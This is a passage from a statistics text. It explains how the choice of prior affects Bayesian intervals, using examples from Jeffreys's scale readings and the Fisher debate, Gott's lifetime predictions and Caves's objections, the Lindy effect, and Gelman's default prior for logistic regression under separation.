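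*Objective Priors* (2011) notes that 95% intervals from the 1/σ prior match the classical confidence intervals exactly, so 95% of them contain the true value in repeated use. The classical intervals come from the t distribution, which William Gosset published in 1908 under the name "Student". Jeffreys's posterior has the same form, although Gosset used no prior.

The multiplier of 12.706 falls quickly with more readings, to 2.776 for five and 2.262 for ten, against 1.960 for an unlimited number. If a third reading left the sample standard deviation at 0.28, the interval would narrow from ±2.54 to ±0.70, so the third weighing would reduce the uncertainty far more than its share of the data suggests. Jeffreys concluded that a statement of uncertainty from a few observations is useless as a guide to large errors unless it includes the number of observations.

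This posterior also gives a probability of about 0.6% to the letter having a negative weight, because the prior doesn't rule out negative weights.

### Jeffreys, Fisher and the third reading

Jeffreys's original argument for 1/σ, in a 1932 paper on the theory of errors, considered where a third reading would fall relative to the first two. If three readings come from the same source, each is equally likely to be the middle one, so the third falls between the first two with probability 1/3. Jeffreys argued that this probability should stay the same for any particular pair when the analyst knows nothing about μ or σ, because the analyst then has no standard for judging whether the gap between the two readings is large or small. He then looked for the prior that gives 1/3 for every pair and obtained 1/σ.

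Under the 1/σ prior, the predictive distribution for a third reading is Cauchy, like the posterior for the weight. It has the same centre but is √3 times as wide. The probability that the third reading lands between 9.8 and 10.2 is exactly 1/3.

R. A. Fisher attacked the argument in the *Proceedings of the Royal Society*. He accepted that the third reading falls between the first two 1/3 of the time when all three are drawn afresh each time. But when a third reading is added to a pair already recorded, the frequency depends on the pair. If the readings are normal, the third lands between the first two about 16% of the time among pairs half a standard deviation apart, and about 90% of the time among pairs four standard deviations apart. The frequency averages 1/3 across all pairs, but few pairs have a frequency of 1/3.

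Jeffreys replied that the 1/3 was a probability and that Fisher had treated it as a frequency. An analyst who doesn't know σ can't tell whether a gap of 0.4 grams is half a standard deviation or four, and so can't use either the 16% or the 90%. *Theory of Probability* later stated that the probability is the same for every gap only when everything the analyst knows about σ comes from the readings. If the analyst had other information about σ, and it showed that the readings were four standard deviations apart, the true value would very probably lie between them.

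Both were right about the quantity they had in mind. In practice, the condition is the weak point of Jeffreys's argument, because a person who owns a letter scale knows that its readings don't scatter by a kilogram. By Jeffreys's own account, the probability is then no longer exactly 1/3.

The dispute grew out of Jeffreys's research on earthquakes. According to *The Fisher–Jeffreys Exchange, 1932–1934* (2002), he was using them to study the Earth's interior, and the published average travel times of their waves were thought to be wrong by up to 30 seconds, which made the treatment of errors a pressing matter. Edmund Whittaker reviewed Fisher's attack for the Royal Society and described it as short and interesting in his *Referee's report* (1932). Lane (1980), in *Fisher, Jeffreys, and the Nature of Probability*, concludes that Fisher rejected some parts of the Bayesian theory and failed to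 understand others. According to Aldrich (2005), in *The Statistical Education of Harold Jeffreys*, Jeffreys wrote *Theory of Probability*, a full Bayesian treatment of statistics, after the exchange.

### Why not 1/σ²?

A change of unit does not by itself determine the prior on σ. Multiplying an improper prior by a constant leaves the posterior unchanged, so a prior proportional to any power of σ, including a flat prior, gives an interval that converts correctly from grams to ounces. Jaynes's condition is stricter because it requires the prior itself to give a range the same mass whether the range is expressed in grams or ounces.

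Even that condition gives a different result if the analyst applies it literally to both quantities. Changing from grams to ounces rescales the weight μ as well as the spread σ, each by the same factor a. The area of a small rectangle of values is then multiplied by a², and the same steps as before lead to 1/σ². Jaynes instead rescaled only the deviations of the readings from μ and let μ shift. *Bayesian approach to clustering real value, categorical and network data* (2008) attributes the discrepancy to this choice, which it considers an oversight.

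The general rule based on Fisher information, which gives Beta(½, ½) for a success rate, gives 1/σ² when μ and σ are both unknown. Jeffreys rejected this result because of what the rule implies when several averages share one spread. Kass and Wasserman (1996), in *The Selection of Prior Distributions by Formal Rules*, illustrate the objection with 30 observations. For given sample averages and a given pooled spread, the rule would leave an analyst as certain about each of ten averages as about a single average estimated from all 30. Jeffreys instead judged μ and σ independently and applied the rule to each separately, which leads back to a flat density times 1/σ.

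For the letter, the 1/σ² prior gives 10 ± 0.61, a quarter of the width of the 1/σ interval. This is too narrow by a standard Fisher would have accepted, because in repeated use only 80% of these 95% intervals contain the true weight. Under the 1/σ² prior, the chance that a third reading falls between the first two is ½ for every pair, although over all pairs this happens only a third of the time. These results are a stronger reason to prefer 1/σ than either version of the invariance argument.

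### Two identical readings

Now suppose both readings are 10.0. The gap, and therefore d, is zero, so the interval of 12.706 × d on each side shrinks to a point. The density for the weight becomes 1/(μ − 10)², which has infinite mass around 10, so the posterior is improper again. Both maximum likelihood and the ignorance prior now imply that the scale has no measurement error.

Two measurements can be identical because scales round, although continuous measurements in theory never coincide. If this scale shows tenths of a gram and its true standard deviation is 0.2 grams, about one pair in seven will be identical.

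The remedy is a small amount of knowledge about the scatter. Suppose the analyst believes that letter scales of this age typically scatter by about 0.2 grams, and counts that belief as one observation. The prior for σ is then the ignorance prior multiplied by the likelihood of one imaginary reading that missed a known weight by 0.2:

(1/σ) × (1/σ) exp( −0.2² / 2σ² )

This density is proper and very broad. Half of its probability lies above 0.30 grams, and the central 95% runs from 0.09 to 6.4 grams. The exponential term makes the density fall to zero as the spread approaches zero, so a spread of zero is no longer possible.

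The estimated variance is the sum of squared errors divided by the degrees of freedom. The imaginary reading contributes a squared error of 0.04 and one degree of freedom, and the two identical readings contribute zero and one more degree of freedom. The estimated variance is therefore 0.04 / 2, or 0.02, and the standard error of the average of the two readings is √(0.02 / 2), or 0.1. With two degrees of freedom the multiplier is 4.303 instead of 12.706, so the interval is 10 ± 0.43.

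When the readings are identical, the prior alone determines the width of that interval, which is always 2.15 times the guessed spread. The analyst should therefore check how other guesses would change it. The table gives the half-width of the 95% interval for three sets of readings. The set of ten readings has the same sample standard deviation, 0.28, as the pair 9.8 and 10.2.

| Guessed spread, worth one observation | 10.0 and 10.0 | 9.8 and 10.2 | Ten readings |
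|---|---|---|---|
| No guess (1/σ prior) | none | 2.54 | 0.20 |
| 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.61 | 0.19 |
| 0.2 | 0.43 | 0.75 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 4.30 | 4.35 | 0.48 |

With measurements of 9.8 and 10.2, a reasonable prior guess at the spread, given the weight of one observation, narrows the interval for the average from ±2.54 to ±0.75. The guess has such a large effect because the two measurements supply only one degree of freedom for estimating the spread.

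Guessing too large a spread does more harm than guessing too small a one. After ten readings, a guess ten times too small no longer matters, but one ten times too large still more than doubles the interval. In that case the squared error of the imaginary reading is 4, while those of the ten real readings add up to 0.72. Although the prior counts as only one observation, it outweighs the data, as the single imaginary event did for very rare risks.

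An analyst could instead keep the 1/σ prior and rule out a scatter below some limit. With a lower limit of 0.01 grams, two readings of 10.0 give 10 ± 0.11, and with a limit of 0.05 they give 10 ± 0.56. The limit alone sets the width here too, so this approach only changes which number the analyst has to guess.

### Whether any prior expresses ignorance

The derivations depend on one particular description of the unknown. Jeffreys conceded that there was no conclusive reason to describe a scale's errors by σ rather than by h = 1/(σ√2), the precision constant that astronomers and physicists of the period often used. An analyst who claims ignorance and spreads belief evenly has to choose which of the two to spread it over. The table shows how each choice affects the results for the letter, with a flat prior on μ throughout.

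| Flat on | Density for σ | Readings needed | Half-width, 9.8 and 10.2 | Half-width, ten readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance σ² | σ | 4 | none | 0.24 |
| Spread σ | constant | 3 | none | 0.22 |
| Logarithm of σ | 1/σ | 2 | 2.54 | 0.20 |
| Precision constant h | 1/σ² | 2 | 0.61 | 0.19 |
| Squared precision h² | 1/σ³ | 2 | 0.37 | 0.18 |

Each row uses a prior meant to express ignorance about the spread. With two measurements, the results range from no interval to one narrower than the shortcut's.

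The Nuclear TALENT notes illustrate the same effect with a picture of straight lines through a fixed point. If the slope is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10, nine lines out of ten are steeper than 45 degrees, so a uniform prior on the slope is far from uniform on the angle.

Norton (2008), in *Ignorance and Indifference*, argues that no choice of scale can repair this, because complete ignorance is not a probability distribution. In one example, a glass holds wine and water, and the ratio of water to wine is somewhere between ½ and 2. The probability that there is more water than wine is 2/3 if all values of that ratio are equally likely, but 1/3 if all values of the ratio of wine to water are equally likely. The two descriptions are symmetric, so there is no reason to prefer one. A density proportional to 1/ratio treats both alike and gives a probability of ½, but Norton shows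 that arbitrarily many other densities also satisfy the symmetry.

Norton also objects to the change-of-unit argument. Jaynes illustrated it with two observers whose watches run at different rates, and argued that because both are in the same state of knowledge, they must use the same function. Norton answers that the observers know how their units are related. If one counts in minutes and the other in seconds, both know that the first will report a number sixty times smaller. Their situations are similar but not identical, so giving them the same prior is plausible but not logically required.

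In Norton's alternative, an ignorant person gives the same degree of belief to every outcome that might or might not happen, and to every combination of such outcomes. These degrees of belief can't be probabilities, because the probability of "France or Britain" is the sum of the two separate probabilities. Norton's alternative may well describe ignorance more faithfully, but it is of little use for weighing letters, because Bayes' theorem needs probabilities to produce an interval.

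Jaynes had anticipated some of this in 1968. He answered in part that his method applies indifference to whole problems, while the classical paradoxes come from applying it to events. A careful statement of the problem determines which changes leave it the same, without relying on intuition about which events seem equally likely. The prior density for σ is 1/σ because σ sets the scale of the readings; being positive would not be enough. If the prior is restated for h or for the variance, it is still 1 over that quantity, and each range of scatter keeps the weight it had. An analyst who starts from any description in the table should therefore end up with the third row. This answer works better for the table than for Norton's watches, where the issue is whether the two problems really are the same.

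Jaynes concedes more in his other answer. Nobody's ignorance about scale extends from the size of an atom to the size of the galaxy, so complete ignorance is an idealization, like the points in Euclidean geometry. The invariant prior is a "pre-prior", a starting point to which the analyst must add information. *Bayesian Inference in Processing Experimental Data* likewise treats the 1/σ prior as the limit of a proper prior that covers several orders of magnitude around the values of interest.

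In the letter example, the idealization is harmless if the analyst can rule out only a scatter of more than a kilogram, which narrows the interval from ±2.54 to ±2.53. But anyone who has used a letter scale would rule out a scatter of more than 10 grams, which narrows it to ±1.8. With only two readings, then, including an obvious fact that the ignorance prior omits narrows the interval by more than a quarter.

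At the other extreme, Jeffreys describes an observer who discovers a new star with the naked eye and can fix its position to within about a degree. Later measurements have errors of about one second of arc, which is 1/3,600 of a degree. A prior based on the naked-eye observation is nearly constant across the few seconds of arc consistent with the later measurements, so a flat prior gives practically the same result.

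Kass and Wasserman defend these priors without claiming that they express ignorance. They show that Jeffreys changed his view. In 1931 he held that a given body of data gives a proposition one probability and that anyone who assigns another is wrong. By the 1950s he was comparing the choice of prior to the choice of units of measurement, something scientists could settle by international agreement. When the statistician Leonard Savage remarked that nobody had defined "know nothing" precisely, Jeffreys answered, "but who needs a definition?" Kass and Wasserman therefore call such distributions reference priors, and Norton welcomes the change of name.

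A conventional prior doesn't have to be true, but it must be safe, and Kass and Wasserman judge that no default is safe in a small sample. They consider Jeffreys's rules and their variants reasonable choices when there is plenty of data. The last column of the table above supports this second judgement even at ten readings, where the half-widths range only from 0.18 to 0.24. Kass and Wasserman add that when an improper prior produces a badly behaved posterior, the problem itself may be hard, and a proper but very spread-out prior will probably work badly too. That is what happens with the two readings of 10.0. A prior worth one observation always gives an interval for them, but a sensible interval requires knowing roughly how much a letter scale's readings vary.

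## Guessing how long something will last from its age

A thing's current age is enough to give an interval for its total lifetime, unlike the single reading from an undocumented scale, which gave no interval for the letter's weight. The lifetime is the only unknown, and it can't be shorter than that age.

In 1969 J. Richard Gott, who became an astrophysicist at Princeton, visited the Berlin Wall, which was then eight years old. *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (Caves, 2000) quotes his account of the visit. Gott reasoned that the date was nothing special, so it was equally likely to fall anywhere in the Wall's lifetime and had a 50% chance of falling in the middle half. The Wall's future would be three times as long as its past at the start of the middle half, and a third as long at the end. Gott therefore told a friend that the Wall had a 50% chance of lasting between 2⅔ and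 24 more years. It came down 20 years later.

### One age and a scale-invariant prior

The Bayesian version starts with the scale-invariant prior, so the density for the Wall's total duration T is proportional to 1/T. If the visit falls at a random moment in the Wall's life, the likelihood of finding it at age eight is also proportional to 1/T, provided that T is more than eight years, and zero otherwise. The posterior is proportional to 1/T² above eight years, and the chance that the total exceeds x is

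P(T > x) = age / x

For the Wall, the probability that the total lifetime exceeds x years is 8/x, for x of at least 8. The median total is 16 years, so the median time remaining is 8 years. The 95% interval runs from 8.2 to 320 years for the total, and so from 0.2 to 312 years for the time remaining. The upper limit for the time remaining is about 1,500 times the lower limit.

Jeffreys used the same calculation for a traveller who arrives in an unfamiliar town and sees a tram numbered 100. If the trams are numbered from 1 upwards, there is a 50% chance that the town has at least 200 of them and a 10% chance that it has at least 1,000.

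### An infinite average

The posterior for the Wall is proper, but its mean is infinite. Durations between 8 and 80 years add 18.4 years to the mean, and so does every further tenfold range. Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, warns that the mean of such a distribution depends entirely on durations far longer than any observed.

A loose upper limit fixes this. Suppose the analyst is sure only that the Wall won't stand for more than 800 years, a hundred times its age. The mean total lifetime is then 8.08 × ln(100), or about 37 years. The table shows how much the choice of limit matters.

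| Upper limit on the total (years) | Median total | Mean total | Upper end of 95% interval for time remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 14.5 | 20.5 | 57 |
| 800 | 15.8 | 37.2 | 222 |
| 8,000 | 16.0 | 55.3 | 300 |
| None | 16.0 | infinite | 312 |

The median hardly changes, so an analyst who wants only a typical figure doesn't need to choose the limit carefully. The mean changes by about 18 years for each tenfold increase in the limit, which is tolerable if the limit is right to within a factor of ten.

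The prior also needs a lower limit to be proper, because 1/T has infinite mass near zero. Any lower limit below eight years gives the same posterior, since the Wall has already stood that long.

### Gott's predictions

Gott published the method in *Nature* as *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993). The Copernican principle is the assumption that an observer's position is not special. Gott usually predicts, with 95% confidence, that a thing's remaining lifetime will be between 1/39 and 39 times its current age. Homo sapiens is about 200,000 years old, so Gott gave it between 5,100 and 7.8 million more years.

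Gott (2007), in *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program*, tracked the outcomes of other predictions. On the day the *Nature* paper appeared, 44 plays and musicals were running on and off Broadway. By 2016, according to Ord, 42 had closed, all within the predicted limits. Gott also counted 313 world leaders in power that day. By 2003, 295 had left office within their limits and 17 had not, a success rate of just under 95%.

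This record is weak evidence that 1/T was a good prior for any one show or government. On a randomly chosen date, about 95% of the things in progress will be in the middle 95% of their lives, whatever the distribution of their lifetimes. The tallies therefore test whether 27 May 1993 was an ordinary day for theatres and governments.

Ord shows the same thing with human lives. If someone guessed, in every year of every person's life, that the person had as many years left as they had already lived, exactly half of the guesses would be too high and half too low. But nearly all the guesses would be far too low for children and far too high for old people. Fisher had objected to Jeffreys on similar grounds, arguing that a frequency that holds over all pairs of readings need not hold for the particular pair observed.

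In 1999 the physicist Caves collected the ages of 24 dogs belonging to members of his department and picked the six that were more than ten years old. Gott's rule gave each an even chance of reaching twice its age. Caves offered to bet Gott $1,000 per dog that it wouldn't, at odds of two to one in Gott's favour, but Gott declined. *Predicting future duration from present age* (Caves, 2008) reports that all six dogs died before reaching twice their 1999 ages, an outcome with a probability of 1 in 64 under Gott's rule.

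Gott answered that the rule applies to a random dog, or to all 24, and that the oldest dogs are special by definition. That is correct, but it limits the rule a lot, because the rule needs the dog's age, and anyone who knows the age also knows whether the dog is old.

### What Caves would use instead

In Caves's other examples, the observer also knows a time scale that the scale-invariant prior leaves out, such as a human lifespan or the setting of a timer. Under that prior, a woman celebrating her 50th birthday would have an even chance of living past 100 and a one-in-three chance of living past 150. A prisoner who knows that a timer will release poison gas after 30 minutes, and sees that it has been running for 20, would have a two-thirds chance of surviving at least ten more minutes.

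For institutions the scale is vaguer, but Caves argues it still exists. *Nature* was 123 years old in 1993, and Gott's rule gave it a 50% chance of lasting another 123 years. Management and readers' loyalties turn over within a human lifetime, so Caves tried a constant one-in-60 risk of closure each year, which cuts the chance to 13%. Letting the risk decline with age, on the theory that success breeds success, raises it to about 30%. Caves doesn't insist on any of these figures, and says a journal's subscriber numbers and accounts would be a better guide than any prior.

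Caves also found a gap in the derivation. The probability that an observer arriving at a random time finds something still in progress is proportional to its total duration T. This factor of T cancels the 1/T in the likelihood. The observer therefore learns from the Wall's age only that it lasts at least eight years, and the relative probabilities of longer durations stay as they were in the prior. To get Gott's rule, the prior over all walls, including those that nobody visits while they stand, has to be proportional to 1/T².

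If an analyst applies the 1/T prior to all walls, the correction makes the posterior proportional to 1/T above eight years. This posterior is improper, so it has no median. With an upper limit of 800 years, the median total lifetime is 80 years instead of 16, and with a limit of 8,000 years it is 253. The upper limit therefore determines the median, whereas it had almost no effect without the correction.

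Gott replies that the 1/T prior already describes things found in progress. If lifetimes follow some distribution whose typical length is unknown, giving more weight to long-lived things, which are more likely to be found in progress, doesn't change the 1/T form. Caves agrees that the rule follows if the 1/T prior applies to things found in progress, but they disagree about whether anyone ever knows so little about the time scale. Caves thinks time scales are easy to identify for most of the things Gott discusses. Gott says he uses the prior because he doesn't know the scale, not because he believes there isn't one.

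Gott doesn't dispute that data improve on the rule. On the day of the *Nature* paper, Bill Clinton had been US president for 127 days. Gott gives three 95% intervals for the time Clinton had left:

| Information used | Days remaining |
|---|---|
| Clinton's time in office only | 3 to 4,953 |
| Terms of earlier presidents | 72 to 4,295 |
| Earlier presidents and constitutional rules | 226 to 2,796 |

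Clinton left office 2,795 days later. All three intervals contained this value, the last by a single day, but the first would have been of little use to anyone who knew the constitutional limit on a president's time in office.

### The Lindy effect

The Lindy effect is the tendency for things with longer pasts to have longer futures. The mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot named it after an anecdote about comedians' careers and a New York delicatessen, and the writer Nassim Taleb made it popular. Taleb describes books and technologies as growing more robust the longer they survive.

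Ord shows that Gott's rule can hold without anything becoming more robust. Suppose the Wall has a constant but unknown failure rate, and the analyst considers every rate from 0 to 1 per year equally plausible. Averaged over those rates, the chance of lasting 8 years is 12.5% and the chance of lasting 16 is 6.25%, so a wall that has reached 8 has an even chance of reaching 16, as under Gott's rule. The analyst's expected failure rate has dropped from 0.5 to about 0.125 per year, because a wall with a high rate would probably have fallen by now, but the actual rate hasn't changed.

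Laplace's rule of succession has the same property. After ten operations without a death, a flat prior on the risk of death gives exactly a 50% chance that the next 11 patients will all survive.

The effect still holds if the failure rate rises as a power of age, but not if it rises exponentially, as human mortality does in later life. It also fades at long durations if the analyst is certain that the failure rate exceeds some minimum. Such a minimum has a similar but more gradual effect than the 800-year limit.

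Popular accounts often say that the mean time remaining equals the age. Ord points out that this is a different rule from the one for the median. The two rules can't both hold at every age. The rule for the mean requires the chance of a total lifetime longer than x to be (age/x)², which for the Wall gives a median of only 3.3 more years.

### Completed lifetimes override the prior

A few finished examples of the same kind of thing quickly replace the scale-invariant prior. Suppose lifetimes follow an exponential distribution, meaning a constant failure rate λ, and the prior for λ is proportional to 1/λ. If n completed lifetimes add up to S years, the likelihood is proportional to λ^n × e^(−λS), and the posterior for λ is proportional to

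λ^(n − 1) × e^(−λS)

This is a gamma distribution, the same family as the prior for the rate of phone calls. For a given λ, the next lifetime exceeds x with probability e^(−λx). Averaging that over the posterior gives

P(next > x) = (S / (S + x))^n

The table compares the cases in which the analyst has observed one completed lifetime of 8 years, has observed ten that average 8 years, or knows that the true average is 8 years.

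| | One lifetime | Ten lifetimes | Average known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median of the next (years) | 8.0 | 5.7 | 5.5 |
| Mean of the next (years) | infinite | 8.9 | 8.0 |
| 95% interval (years) | 0.2 to 312 | 0.2 to 36 | 0.2 to 30 |
| Chance that the next exceeds 100 years | 7.4% | 0.03% | 0.0004% |

One completed lifetime of 8 years gives the same interval as one age of 8 years, and the mean is infinite in both cases. Ten completed lifetimes give nearly the same interval as knowing the average lifetime exactly.

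The age of the thing itself then has little effect on the estimate. Under this model, an unfinished lifetime adds its years to S but nothing to n. After ten completed lifetimes averaging 8 years, the median remaining life of something now 8 years old is 6.3 years. For something 40 years old it is 8.6 years, where Gott's rule would give 40. But with an average lifetime of 8 years, fewer than one in a hundred items last 40 years, so an analyst who finds one should ask whether it is the same kind of thing as the other ten.

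The exponential model is an assumption too, and for many things it is wrong. In *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition*, Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2006) used data on several kinds of duration and quantity to work out the best prediction for each. Human lifespans cluster around 75 years, so the best guess for the lifespan of an 18-year-old man is about 75 years, whereas the scale-invariant prior gives 36. The best guess for a film's total takings is about one and a half times its takings so far. The best guess for the total length of a pharaoh's reign is the time already served plus a constant of about six and a half years.

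Griffiths and Tenenbaum also asked 350 students to make such guesses. The median answers followed the different patterns closely and didn't fit a single 1/T prior. For pharaohs, the students guessed too high, though in the right pattern, apparently because they thought a typical reign lasted 30 years. A follow-up with the same main title, *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition*, suggests that most of this accuracy may come from averaging many people's answers.

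### When an age is enough

In *How to Predict Future Duration from Present Age*, the philosophers Monton and Kierland defend Gott with an example in which the observer plausibly knows nothing relevant except age. A visitor to another planet sees two geysers with clocks showing how long each has been erupting, one for ten minutes and the other for ten years. It would be odd to expect both to stop equally soon. The philosopher Elliott Sober had argued that someone without data should go and get some. Monton and Kierland reply that the visitor still needs an expectation in the meantime.

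The prior is reasonable for the geysers because the visitor arrived at no particular moment, has seen no eruption end, and can't say whether eruptions usually last minutes or centuries. The timing matters as much as the ignorance, and Gott advises against using the rule at a wedding, where the guests have come to see the beginning. The prior is harder to justify for the Berlin Wall, because a visitor in 1969 knew something about how long governments and borders last. An upper limit of 80 years on the wall's total lifespan would have been defensible, and it would have cut the top of the interval from 312 more years to 57 while changing the median by less than two years.

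A known schedule is the clearest reason to drop the prior. *Not All Memories Age the Same* (2026) measured how quickly newer facts replace older ones in databases. In all six groups of facts from Wikipedia and nine of ten from clinical records, older facts were less likely to be replaced. The exception was chemotherapy drugs, which doctors give in courses of fixed length.

At the other extreme, *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024) applies the Lindy effect to signals from alien technology. Nobody has seen such a signal begin or end, so there is no S or n for the formula. The paper therefore has to assume that alien technologies develop much as ours have.

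## Predicting a yes-or-no outcome when one factor separates the cases perfectly

For the hospital with no deaths in ten operations, the analyst wanted a single probability. More often the question is how a probability depends on other things, such as how sex, race and income affect a person's chance of voting Republican. The standard tool is logistic regression:

ln( p / (1 − p) ) = α + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …

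Here p is the probability of a yes and the x's are the factors. The left side is the logarithm of the odds, called the logit. It is 0 when p is 50%, about −4.6 when p is 1% and about 4.6 when p is 99%. The intercept α is the logit when every factor is 0. Each coefficient β is the change in the logit when its factor rises by one unit. That rise multiplies the odds by e^β, the odds ratio, so a coefficient of 0.7 roughly doubles the odds.

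### An infinite coefficient

In *A Weakly Informative Default Prior Distribution for Logistic and Other Regression Models* (2008), Gelman, Jakulin and colleagues fitted this model to a national survey of voters for each US presidential election from 1952 to 2000. A talk by the same group, *Bayesian generalized linear models and an appropriate default prior* (2008), lists the maximum likelihood estimates for four of those years. The coefficient for black respondents compares their support for the Republican with that of other respondents of the same sex and income.

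| Election | Coefficient for black respondents | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | −1.03 | 0.36 |
| 1964 | −16.83 | 420.40 |
| 1968 | −3.64 | 0.59 |
| 1972 | −2.63 | 0.27 |

In 1964 no black respondent in the survey supported the Republican, Barry Goldwater. The best-fitting odds ratio is therefore zero, and its logarithm is minus infinity. The software moves toward that value in steps and stops after a set number of them, so the estimate of −16.83 only reflects where it stopped. The standard error is just as meaningless. The usual significance test divides the estimate by its standard error, which here gives 0.04 in absolute value. An analyst relying on that test would conclude that there was no evidence of a racial divide, although the survey's divide was sharpest in that election.

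Separation occurs when some weighted sum of the factors sorts the yes cases from the no cases. The 1964 survey is an example of quasi-complete separation, because race predicted the vote perfectly for black respondents only. Complete separation would require the factors to predict everyone's vote.

Boonstra, Barbaro and Sen (2018) explain in *Default Priors for the Intercept Parameter in Logistic Regressions* why no finite maximum likelihood estimate exists in this case. If a set of coefficients separates the cases perfectly, doubling all of them moves every predicted probability closer to the observed outcome. The likelihood therefore rises, and doubling again raises it further. Adelin Albert and J. A. Anderson proved in 1984 that separable data have no finite maximum likelihood estimates.

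*An investigation of penalization and data augmentation to improve convergence* attributes separation mainly to strong effects and to too little information, for example when the outcome or a factor is rare, so it can occur even in a large sample. Many analysts drop factors until the software stops giving warnings, but Gelman and colleagues point out that this tends to remove the strongest predictors. Others collect more cases until the separation disappears, which *Bring More Data!* found to be adequate but inefficient compared with applying a correction to the original sample.

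### A default prior worth about one trial

Suppose that all five people with some factor answer yes, while people without it are known to split evenly, so the intercept α is 0. The logit for the five is then the factor's coefficient, θ. The likelihood is (e^θ / (1 + e^θ))^5, which keeps rising towards 1 as θ grows, so the maximum likelihood estimate is infinite.

Now add one imaginary trial that was half a success and half a failure. A whole success would multiply the likelihood by p and a whole failure by 1 − p, so half of each multiplies it by the square roots:

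√p × √(1 − p) = e^(θ/2) / (1 + e^θ)

With this factor included, the curve peaks where p is 5.5 / 6. The odds are 5.5 to 0.5, or 11 to 1, so the estimated coefficient is ln 11, or about 2.4. The Beta(½, ½) prior for a success rate gives the same answer, because it also counts as half a success and half a failure.

Gelman and colleagues built their default prior from this imaginary trial. The curve e^(θ/2) / (1 + e^θ) is close to a t distribution with seven degrees of freedom and a scale of 2.5. They replaced the t distribution with a Cauchy distribution of the same scale, which gives more probability to very large values, because they expected many small coefficients and a few large ones. For five successes in five trials, the Cauchy prior also gives an estimate of 2.4 for θ.

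A shift of 5 on the logit scale takes a probability from about 1% to 50%, or from 50% to about 99%. Gelman and colleagues argue that a single factor rarely has an effect that large, and that a shift of 10, from 1% to 99%, is hardly ever seen. Their Cauchy prior with scale 2.5 is looser than this would suggest, since it still puts 30% of its probability on coefficients beyond ±5 and 16% on coefficients beyond ±10.

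A limit of 5 makes sense only if a one-unit change in the factor is a meaningful change. For a voter's age, the coefficient per month is a twelfth of the coefficient per year. Their recipe therefore rescales the inputs first:

1. Shift each yes-or-no input to have a mean of zero, keeping a difference of 1 between no and yes. If 10% of a sample is black, the input becomes 0.9 for black respondents and −0.1 for the rest.
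2. Shift each numerical input to a mean of zero and divide it by two standard deviations. One unit then takes a case from one standard deviation below average to one above, which is comparable to going from no to yes when a sample splits evenly.
3. Give each coefficient an independent Cauchy prior with centre 0 and scale 2.5, and the intercept a Cauchy prior with scale 10.

Rescaling also tightens the prior on interactions, which measure how the effect of one factor depends on others. Three evenly split yes-or-no inputs take the values ±½, so their product takes the values ±⅛. A coefficient of 5 on that product shifts the logit by only 1.25 as the product goes from −⅛ to ⅛. This suits analysts, who usually expect interactions to be smaller than main effects.

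The software fits the model by solving a series of weighted least-squares problems. A normal prior adds one pseudo-observation to each problem, as it did for the parcel. A Cauchy prior is a mixture of normal priors of different widths, so the software re-estimates the width for each coefficient as it goes. Larger coefficients get wider priors, so they are shrunk proportionally less. If we ignore the uncertainty in the estimate, a coefficient of 0.5 gets a normal prior with a standard deviation of about 1.8, and a coefficient of 10 gets one of about 7.3.

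### Voters, a toxin and 45 data sets

On the election surveys, the prior produced a stable coefficient for 1964 and left the other years essentially unchanged. A normal prior and a t prior with the same scale did the same, so the surveys do little to distinguish between priors. They do show that the prior is harmless when there are plenty of data.

The toxin experiment is a harder test because it has only 20 animals. Researchers gave each of four doses to five animals, and the deaths were 0, 1, 3 and 5, from the lowest dose to the highest. The data aren't separated, so maximum likelihood gives a finite coefficient for the rescaled dose, 10.2 with a standard error of 6.4. The Cauchy prior reduces the coefficient to 5.4, with a standard error of 2.2. A two-standard-deviation increase in dose therefore multiplies the estimated odds of death by about 27,000 under maximum likelihood and about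 220 with the Cauchy prior.

The maximum likelihood curve passes almost exactly through the four observed death rates. The Bayesian curve fits them less closely, but its misses are small for groups of five animals. At the second dose, one animal in five (20%) died and the Bayesian curve predicts 27%, while the standard error of a rate from five animals is about 20 percentage points. Gelman and colleagues conclude that the large shrinkage only shows how little information the maximum likelihood estimate was based on.

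Separation also causes problems when software fits many regressions unattended. In a study of homeless people with HIV, researchers filled in missing answers by predicting each variable from all the others. In the regression predicting who was receiving a treatment called HAART, the maximum likelihood estimate of one coefficient was −20.99, with a standard error of 888.74. With the Cauchy prior, the estimate was −6.74, with a standard error of 1.22, and the whole procedure ran without failures.

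The broadest test used 45 public data sets, on subjects including mushrooms, spam and breast cancer. The group divided each data set into five parts and predicted each part with a model fitted to the other four. They scored each prediction by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. The average score was 1.79 for maximum likelihood, which corresponds to a typical probability of 17% for the actual outcome, and around 0.3 for the better priors, which corresponds to 74%. Maximum likelihood did badly because it sometimes gave the actual outcome almost no probability. It would have done even worse if the software hadn't stopped while the estimates were still finite.

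The best prior in this test was a Cauchy distribution with a scale of 0.75. Gelman and colleagues nevertheless recommended 2.5.

### Using less information than one has

Their reason is that a weakly informative prior should, by definition, contain less information than the analyst has. If 0.75 describes how coefficients vary across real data sets, then choosing 2.5 deliberately understates what is known and stays closer to maximum likelihood, which most analysts were using. The talk explains more openly why anyone would want this, citing conformity with statistical culture, less work than building a specific prior, and robustness.

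An obvious objection to using the wider prior is that a statistician who knows which prior predicts best should use that one. Calling the wider prior "conservative" doesn't settle the matter, because an estimate can be conservative by staying close to the data or by making a modest claim. In the toxin experiment, the estimate of 10.2 is conservative in the first sense and the estimate of 5.4 in the second. According to the talk, a predicted probability of zero is not conservative at all when judged by how well it predicts new cases.

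The evidence for 0.75 is also weaker than it looks. The 45 data sets were collected for convenience, not sampled from the problems analysts meet. The group converted every numerical input into yes-or-no indicators and did no further rescaling, so 0.75 was the best scale for inputs that the recipe would treat differently. No single prior was best for every data set. The best scale was 0.8 for the spam data and 2.8 for a data set on chess endgames, both with somewhat lighter tails than the Cauchy. These are good reasons for some safety margin, but they don't show that it should be more than a factor of three. The talk lists how to formalise such trade-offs as an open question.

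The scale of the prior matters mainly when data are scarce. With five successes in five trials, a scale of 0.75 gives a coefficient of 1.1, or odds of 3 to 1, while a scale of 2.5 gives a coefficient of 2.4, or odds of 11 to 1. With 50 successes in 50 trials, the same scales give coefficients of 4.8 and 5.1.

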